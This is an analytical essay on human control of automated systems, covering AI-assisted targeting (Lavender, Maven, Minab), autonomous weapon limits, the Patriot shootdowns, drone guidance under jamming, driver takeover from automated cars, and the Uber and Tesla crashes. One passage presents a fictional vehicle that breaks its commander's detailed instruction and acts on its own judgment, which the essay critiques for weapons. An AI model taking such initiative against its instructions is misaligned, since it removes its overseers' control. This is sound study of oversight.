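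According to the extract that Longreads (2024) published, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army allegedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, gives the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets.

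If the error rate held across the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The reported check of each target's sex would have caught the women among them but none of the men, even if officers had taken more time over it.

The army disputes this account. It says that the software only advises and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024), and it told CNN that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. Kahn and colleagues, who cite a later Washington Post investigation, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. Both the 20 seconds and the 10% come from anonymous officers, so neither is established. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, the main failure may have come before anyone reviewed a name, when commanders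 accepted a low confidence threshold, which puts more of the wrong people on the list.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Accounts differ on what the AI inside Maven did. The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article carried by the Oman Observer, says Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central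 Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

On that first morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall separated it from the compound by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The main American targeting database still listed the site as a military facility.

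NDTV summarises a Bloomberg investigation for which reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. Intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The uncorrected entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and the school was among those recommended for the first day. The order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site because the rules did not require it.

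Nobody has shown that AI mistook the school for a military building or decided to attack it. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and old data, and said software that compares satellite images might have caught the mistake. Bloomberg's sources later alleged that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

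CNN's sources gave a different account of the warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* quotes them as saying that the targeting platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that staff ignored these alerts for "expediency". Perhaps some people expected warnings that others had dismissed. In both accounts, the people reviewing the target did not find out what the building had become.

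A UN-backed fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. Pentagon officials planned to withhold their own report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until investigators publish it, the claim of over-reliance on Maven depends on the accounts of anonymous officials.

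### How many minutes each target gets

The time available to check each target is roughly the number of reviewers times the minutes each can work, divided by the number of targets. Suppose 20 people each review targets for 12 hours a day and do nothing else, and a single commander approves every strike during one 12-hour shift. The reviewers then have a total of 14,400 minutes a day.

| Proposed targets a day | One reviewer per target | Two reviewers, each checking separately | The commander's time per target |
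|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 minutes | 72 minutes each | 7.2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes each | 43 seconds |

According to The Conversation, Israel's AI produces 100 bombing targets a day. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If all 2,000 had reviewed targets for 12 hours a day, they could have spent 24 person-hours on each of 1,000 targets.

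These figures do not describe the review before the Iran strikes, because analysts had prepared many of those targets years earlier. They are also based on equal time for every target, whereas a good reviewer would pass quickly over an isolated radar station and spend longer on a building in a town. Still, a reviewer has to suspect a problem before giving a target extra time, and nothing in the database entry for Minab looked suspicious.

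### Better checks and a slower pace

The remedy with the most support is checking a system's output against independent evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. At Minab, recent commercial satellite images would have been enough for such a check. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

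Software could do some of this checking. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing each target with public maps and sending any anomaly to a person, according to a syndicated article on NDTV about the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine. Since the strike, Palantir has added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI, and staff may come to trust these tools too much as well. If CNN's sources are right, an alert that staff can dismiss is too weak, and the system should block approval until a named person has resolved the alert.

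A headquarters could also require reviewers to write down why a target is lawful and what evidence they relied on. The case for this is more indirect. The requirement fits Romeo and Conti's finding about critical engagement, but a reviewer could have met it by writing "male" as the reason for approving one of Lavender's targets. Reviewers would have to cite evidence that distinguishes a fighter from a civilian, from a source other than the software's summary. Explanations from the software are a poor substitute, because those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

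Training and better forms also can't give reviewers more time. If a proper check takes two hours, the 20 reviewers in the example can handle 120 targets a day, so a commander who wants every target checked properly has to cap the number at 120. The evidence for caps is mostly this arithmetic, together with the officials' complaint that haste contributed to the Minab strike. Horowitz and Kahn found more deference in harder rounds, but those rounds cut the time from 10 seconds to 7, which is weak evidence about the effect of cutting a check from two hours to 15 minutes.

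A cap would sometimes let a real target escape. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished in comments to Bloomberg between targets that forces find during combat and targets planned in advance, for which there is less excuse to rush. In Iran the planners wanted to paralyse the enemy's forces before they could respond, so spreading the first day's strikes over a week would have been a military disadvantage. Delay is riskiest with missile launchers, which can fire back or move. It is much less risky with a building that has stood in the same place for years, and a commander could let such targets wait until somebody has looked at a recent photograph.

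## Limits set before launch and the power to abort

A commander can delay a strike on a building to check the target again, but may have only seconds to stop a missile heading for a ship. When nobody can approve each shot, people control the weapon through limits set before launch and any power they keep to stop it. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, studied these controls with the ICRC and grouped them into limits on the weapon, control over its surroundings, and supervision while it operates. When one is weak, the others have to be stricter. For example, a weapon that nobody can watch needs a narrower target profile and an area without civilians.

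### Six limits and how they fail

A limit on target type rules out most of what the weapon might encounter. In one of the ICRC's examples, the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship. But a profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over will also fit trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Planners can add a no-strike list of mapped schools and hospitals. But a profile describes physical features, and a target can stop being lawful to attack without any change in those features. This is a serious problem with profiles of people. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle can look much like one about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states take it as surrender and others only as a wish to talk. An enemy can also build decoys that fit the profile.

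A smaller area contains fewer things that could wrongly trigger an attack. The commander can also survey it beforehand and try to keep civilians out. Armed forces declare exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and put up barriers and warning signs on land. But people may miss or ignore a warning, and fences around minefields did little to protect civilians. The weapon also needs accurate navigation to stay inside the area. If it finds its position by satellite, an enemy who fakes the signal may lead it out of the area.

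Limits on duration matter because the commander's information goes out of date. An officer who checked a road at noon knows less about it by three o'clock, and SIPRI notes that some weapons could strike days or even months after activation. Even a short limit doesn't remove this problem, because a soldier can surrender within seconds. Location also affects the risk. Ten minutes over a market town may be riskier than a day over open sea, so a time limit does little without a limit on area.

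A cap on the number of engagements can stop a weapon from repeating a mistake, though it cannot prevent the first one. Software that mistakes one ambulance for an armoured vehicle will probably make the same mistake with the next. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions offers a partial precedent. To escape the ban, a munition must, among other things, contain fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to engage a single object. But a cap on each weapon achieves little if a commander can launch fifty at once.

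Commanders can also require that the weapon keep to its task and that its software stay the same after activation. Otherwise, the weapon may stop behaving like the one they activated. The ICRC is particularly worried about machine learning that continues during an attack, and says that states must repeat their legal review if learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. Even with fixed software, a weapon can be unpredictable because it may encounter vehicles unlike any in its training data. A swarm of drones can also behave in ways that its designers did not foresee.

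A fail-safe can make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area. As early as 1907, states agreed that certain sea mines had to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Where the ICRC calls for self-destruction, it also wants a backup that deactivates the weapon if self-destruction fails. A stop command works only if somebody sees the need for it and the signal gets through. Self-destruction requires neither, but it may leave live explosives on the ground or injure people below.

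### An invented example of a search that finds no target

A calculation with invented figures shows how these limits work together. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to look for missile launchers in an area that has none, but has five civilian trucks per square kilometre that look like launchers. The weapon has a 1% chance of wrongly attacking each truck.

The weapon meets 100 such trucks over 20 square kilometres. The chance that it attacks none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 63%. Over 2 square kilometres it meets ten trucks, and the chance falls to about 10%.

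| Search | Civilian lookalikes | Chance of wrongly attacking each | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 square kilometres | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 2 square kilometres | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 square kilometres, better target profile | 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 20 square kilometres, long enough for another 100 trucks to arrive | 200 | 1% | 87% |

A weapon that correctly identifies 99% of the trucks it sees therefore has a better than even chance of attacking civilians in the larger area. Cutting the area to a tenth reduces that risk about as much as cutting the error rate to a tenth, and the commander can cut the area on the day of the attack.

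The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake about one truck doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. Real errors often have a common cause, such as fog or an unfamiliar model of truck. In the extreme case, the weapon either gets all 100 trucks right or, with a probability of 1%, gets them all wrong. The chance of any wrongful attack then falls from 63% to 1%, but the average number stays at one per search because the rare failure causes 100 wrongful attacks. A limit on the number of attacks is most useful when errors occur together. With a limit of one attack, the average number of wrongful attacks per search falls to 0.01 if all the errors occur together, but only to 0.63 if they are independent.

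### Supervising a system that fires in seconds

The supervisor of Phalanx, the American close-in gun, has very little time to intervene. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. In that time a sailor can suspend fire if he already knows that the approaching object is friendly, but he hardly has time to identify it. Most of his control comes from earlier decisions about when to switch the gun to automatic mode and which aircraft to warn away. Vehicle crews also cannot judge each rocket that their active protection systems shoot down. They can, however, switch the systems off when, for instance, their own infantry are walking alongside.

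Longer warning times create a different difficulty because people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them. SIPRI calls this an out-of-the-loop control problem, in which the operator cannot understand an emergency in time to act. Adding people helps up to a point. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose research SIPRI cites, recommend one person for each vehicle, one for each payload (such as a weapon or camera) and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people, which would remove much of the reason for automating them.

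### The two aircraft that Patriot crews shot down in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Late on 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles as two British Tornado aircraft returned from a mission over Iraq. When the second Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot down the Tornado, killing both airmen.

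The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles partly by their flight path and partly by whether they failed to answer its "identification friend or foe" signal, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply with a code. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A descending Tornado whose transponder did not reply met every criterion. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

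The battery crew queried the aircraft's transponder but got no answer. The transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded. The Board counted the missing code as a contributory factor, although the code might not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power.

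Other units might have told the crew what was in the sky, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without a full link to headquarters, but the machine did not fire by itself.

The crew could also have waited. The Board thought the computer would then probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because it seemed to be aimed at the crew's own radar.

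The Board found eight contributory factors, including the computer's criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the faulty transponder and flight routes that took no account of the Patriots' arcs of fire. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The two inquiries agreed that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, so stricter compliance would not have saved the Tornado. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure.

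In early April a Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The AI Incident Database again lists a misclassification by the system, followed by human approval to fire. SIPRI attributes both shootdowns to the out-of-the-loop problem. It cites John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, who recalled the Patriot commander describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

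Boredom does not fully explain the Tornado case. An alert crew would still have seen a missile symbol and no transponder signal, and lacked the wider picture. Ding (2024) argues that earlier decisions about software development by procurement officials and contractors were central to the accident risk. This fits the Board's evidence about the computer's criteria, at least for the Tornado. The target profile, a limit set in advance, was too wide for the war in which the army used it. The crew's approval could have made up for that only if the crew had better information.

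### Drones that finish an attack without a radio link

Pilots steer many attack drones in Ukraine using video from an onboard camera. Jamming breaks the link between pilot and drone, often in the last part of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle while the link still works, and software tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it even if the link then fails. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack, can use the same method.

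Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person has chosen the target, but the pilot can no longer abort the attack once he has marked it. If he marks a truck from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, nobody can call off the attack for the last 20 seconds, even if the driver gets out with his hands up. Nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it either.

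If a drone loses its link and then searches for anything that fits a stored profile, it selects the target itself and is an autonomous weapon. Some cases lie between this and a pilot choosing the target. For example, a pilot may mark a truck, but the software may lose it behind a row of trees and pick up a different one that the pilot never chose.

Drones in Ukraine use terminal guidance towards marked targets, but it is much harder to establish how often they selected targets themselves in 2025 and 2026. The ICRC counts "certain 'loitering' munitions" among the weapons already in use that meet its definition of an autonomous weapon or have modes that do, but it is describing types of weapon, not particular attacks in Ukraine. Anews noted in November 2026 that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks. Hepworth and colleagues find it difficult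 to name a fully autonomous weapon that anyone has successfully deployed. They and the ICRC probably disagree less than it seems, because "fully autonomous" is a higher bar than the ICRC's definition, which includes landmines.

Combat footage rarely shows whether a drone attacked autonomously. A video of a drone hitting a truck may look the same whether a pilot steered it all the way, marked the truck before losing the link, or left the software to find it. A manufacturer's claim that its drone can find targets alone at best describes what the drone can do. To document an autonomous attack, investigators would need records of who marked the target, when the link failed and whether the software then switched to another object.

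SIPRI observed in 2020 that most loitering munitions were meant to operate under human supervision, and warned that enemy jamming could cut it off. A commander therefore has to decide before launch what the munition will do if it loses its link. It can continue only towards a marked target, turn back, destroy itself, or start searching for a target, which leaves the commander with the least control.

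### Human command instead of human control

Jamming is one reason Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that an enemy can attack a constant control link, and that requiring a person to follow each step sacrifices the machine's speed. Their model is mission command, the practice of delegating within a commander's stated intent, which goes back to the Prussian army. They take the term "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who compared a commander's advance instructions for a machine to the directives patients write about their future medical care.

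Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, prioritises concealment over speed, and orders the vehicle to notify him with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour around it adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message but is in a radio dead zone, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once the message gets through. They consider this disciplined initiative because the vehicle broke a detailed instruction to serve the commander's main purpose.

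The example is persuasive partly because the vehicle is an ambulance. If a weapon confined to 2 square kilometres crossed the boundary to strike a valuable target just outside, it would be changing its own task, and later approval could not undo the strike. A weapon therefore needs some limits that it cannot break even to complete its mission, especially on what it may attack and where.

A commander may not know whom a weapon will strike, even if it stays within its limits. The ICRC stresses that the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger an attack, or exactly when and where. The broader the limits, the less the commander knows about who is at risk. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to predict how such a machine will behave in every circumstance. They would instead shape its decisions with constraints and preferences,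 and train commanders and machines together. The ICRC would prohibit any weapon whose effects its user cannot predict with reasonable certainty.

Launching an autonomous weapon differs from sending out a patrol, although Hepworth and colleagues could reply that the captain doesn't know whom the patrol will shoot either. The patrol's members can look at a person and judge whether the law allows them to fire, and a court can try them if they ignore it. A machine cannot take over that legal duty. Hepworth and colleagues insist that a chain of human responsibility always leads to the weapon's deployment. That chain helps settle who answers for a death, but it does not mean anyone judged whether that particular target was lawful.

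This objection is more serious when the orders are broad. An officer who sends a weapon against tanks in 2 square kilometres of empty ground for ten minutes has already judged nearly everything it could hit. If she orders it to stop enemy supplies across a district overnight, her role may still count as "command", but nobody has judged whether the trucks it finds are carrying ammunition or families.

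## The driver as backup

Patriot crews spent long, quiet shifts waiting for a minute when they had to act, and the driver of a partly automated car can be in much the same position. The car does most of the driving, and a person sits behind the wheel in case something goes wrong. Carmakers sell two versions of this arrangement, and the driver has quite different duties in each.

With driver assistance (Level 2), the car may give no warning before it fails. If its cameras miss a stopped lorry, it keeps going, and the driver has to see the lorry, realise that the car isn't slowing down, and brake. Engineers call this a silent failure. A Level 3 system has to detect that it is reaching its limits and issue a transition demand early enough for someone engrossed in a film to start driving.

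### From the film back to the road

Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway is approaching roadworks that its system can't handle. The car sounds a chime and shows a message telling the driver to take over. She looks up from her tablet and has to work out which lane she is in, whether there is a car beside her and why the chime sounded. She puts the tablet down, takes hold of the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. Then she steers or brakes, and the system switches off. Her steering may be unsteady for some time afterwards.

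Researchers usually measure "take-over time", which runs from the demand (or from the appearance of a hazard, if there is no demand) until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all of them in driving simulators. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparing conditions within the same study shows what makes drivers faster or slower.

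| Change in conditions | Average effect on take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower (few studies) |
| Looking at something else with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| A sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster (few studies) |

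Drivers given more time to take over use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so their slower responses are less worrying than they look. The average of nearly 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Practice is a bigger concern, because most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, whereas someone who owns a Level 3 car may go months without a transition demand. Drivers on the road may therefore be slower than these averages suggest.

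The averages also don't show how slow some individuals were. In a lecture, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out that some participants could have taken much longer than the mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The meta-analysis also did not measure how well people drove after taking over. Natasha Merat and colleagues did so in a 2014 simulator study, *Transition to manual*, and found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, so a driver can have her hands on the wheel well before she is fully in control.

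### Ten seconds at motorway speed

UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve Level 3 systems for motorways, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a transition demand. The system keeps driving during that time, and if she doesn't respond, it must then bring the car to a stop. Since 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h, at which a car covers about 361 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's usual maximum for this manoeuvre, it needs another 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop.

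Ten seconds is more than three times the average take-over time. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite judged 10 seconds adequate for a fully distracted driver and less than 7 seconds too short. Ten seconds seems reasonable for taking the wheel, but it leaves little margin for a slow driver, or for one whose steering takes 40 seconds to settle in heavy traffic.

A car can warn its driver 361 metres before roadworks marked on its map, but it cannot give that much warning of a load that falls off a lorry 100 metres ahead. The regulation therefore requires the system to deal with an imminent collision by itself. The system must also check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking or head movements. A Level 3 driver is allowed to watch a film, so she can serve as a backup for problems that the system detects in advance, but not for hazards that it fails to detect.

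### Why people stop watching

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor backups for automated industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can because they consider operators unreliable, then leave them the tasks that can't be automated. One of these is monitoring, but Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour.

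The other task is taking over when the automation fails. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has mostly watched a plant run itself may be out of practice. She also has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than usual. Better automation makes this worse because it gives her fewer chances to practise. A Level 2 driver on a long motorway trip faces both problems. Level 3 drivers do not have to monitor the system, but their skills still fade.

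Carmakers try to keep Level 2 drivers attentive with sensors that detect hands on the steering wheel and cameras that track the head and eyes. If the driver looks away for too long, the car sounds a warning, and some cars eventually slow down. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, assessed the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems and rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

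Drivers may fail to prevent a crash even when a system keeps their eyes on the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After about half an hour, the car approached a stationary car or a large bag and did not avoid it. Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. They apparently expected the car to deal with it, an expectation that a camera tracking the driver's gaze cannot detect.

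### A simulator study of shared steering

One response is to give the driver something to do. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering. In "haptic shared control", the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, and each can sense the other's input. In "traded control", the automation steers until the driver turns the wheel with enough force, then gives up the steering completely until the driver lets go.

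The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, they drove along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles amid oncoming traffic. They could steer but not brake. Each person drove once with full manual control and then four times in each automated mode. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash.

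Under shared control, drivers reacted faster, used less force at the wheel, and kept a longer time margin from the motorcyclist. This weakly supports keeping drivers physically involved. The researchers had told participants the system might cause collisions, and it failed eight times in about 14 minutes, so the experiment could not test whether shared control keeps people alert through hours without a failure.

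After each drive, George and colleagues also asked participants how much control and responsibility they had felt, using questions based on tracking and tracing, the two conditions for meaningful human control. They had predicted 15 links between these ratings and what drivers did, but found only one: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Surprisingly, people who reacted more slowly reported more control. George and colleagues suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one. If that is right, drivers' sense of control is a poor guide to whether they can prevent a crash.

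### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Arizona broadcaster AZPM describes it as the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an automated system that did all the driving on mapped routes. The system was still under development, so an operator sat in the driving seat to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. Although the system was designed to do more than driver assistance, the operator's job was much the same as a Level 2 driver's.

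The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. The times and actions below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
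| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
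| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for a second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Has not yet braked |

The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

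Uber had added the one-second braking delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. It alerted her 0.2 seconds before the crash, which is less than a third of the shortest average take-over time in the meta-analysis. The system was also designed not to brake fully if braking could only make a collision less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its force, but Uber had disabled it to avoid possible radar interference.

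The operator could still have prevented the crash by watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to avoid her. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

But the investigators also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the inattention that develops when a machine rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, the company had cut each car's crew from two people to one, which removed a colleague who might have noticed the danger or reminded her to look up. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The investigators listed Uber's poor risk assessment and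 weak oversight of operators among the contributing causes.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the Benavides verdict

Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2 systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that gave inattentive drivers more warnings. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, reporting at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently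 played a part, and opened another into whether the update was adequate. In October 2025 it began investigating reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes.

The court cases also center on "foreseeable misuse." If Tesla could foresee that drivers would stop watching the road, a court has to decide whether the company should have designed the system differently or whether a driver who ignores the instructions bears all the blame.

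On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked Chevrolet with two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Their lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

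Tesla blamed McGee entirely, noting that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that a federal jury in Miami found the company 33% responsible in August 2025. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* says the company had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

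In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. The company also claims that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek (2026). Applying that cap to Tesla's $42.6 million share would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief asking the court not to impose a duty on carmakers to adopt non-standard features (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). If the court accepts that argument, carmakers may have less reason to install better driver monitoring than their competitors use.

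The victims' side answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of a misled driver (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Tesla has settled several similar cases before trial, most recently in September (Carscoops, 2026, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*). Because settlements leave the legal question open, the appeal matters well beyond this crash.

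A crash in Katy, Texas, shows why investigators need the car's data before they blame the driver or the carmaker. A Tesla Model 3 drove into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the driver said that Autopilot had been on. In June 2026 her family sued both him and Tesla over the design of its driver assistance (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators then found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). A driver may be right that Autopilot was on even when he caused the crash by pressing the accelerator.

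### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Tempe partly fits this description. Uber disabled the emergency braking, removed the second operator and gave the remaining one a job that people are known to do badly, yet she was the only one a criminal court punished. But Elish's idea concerns people with limited control, and the operator had more than that. Although she could do nothing useful in the last fifth of a second, she could have stopped the car a few seconds earlier, and the company's rules forbade using a phone at the wheel. It is fair to hold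 her partly responsible, but it seems unfair that the criminal law dealt only with her share of the responsibility.

The Benavides verdict fits Elish's account less well. Tesla argued that the driver deserved all the blame, as that account would lead one to expect, but the jury disagreed. It assigned two thirds of the responsibility to other causes, chiefly McGee, who was speeding towards an intersection without looking, but still made Tesla pay for its share. A civil jury can divide responsibility like this, whereas the prosecutors in Arizona had to decide separately whether each party had committed a crime. If the appeals court throws out the verdict because McGee was reckless, the case will look much more like an example of a moral crumple zone.

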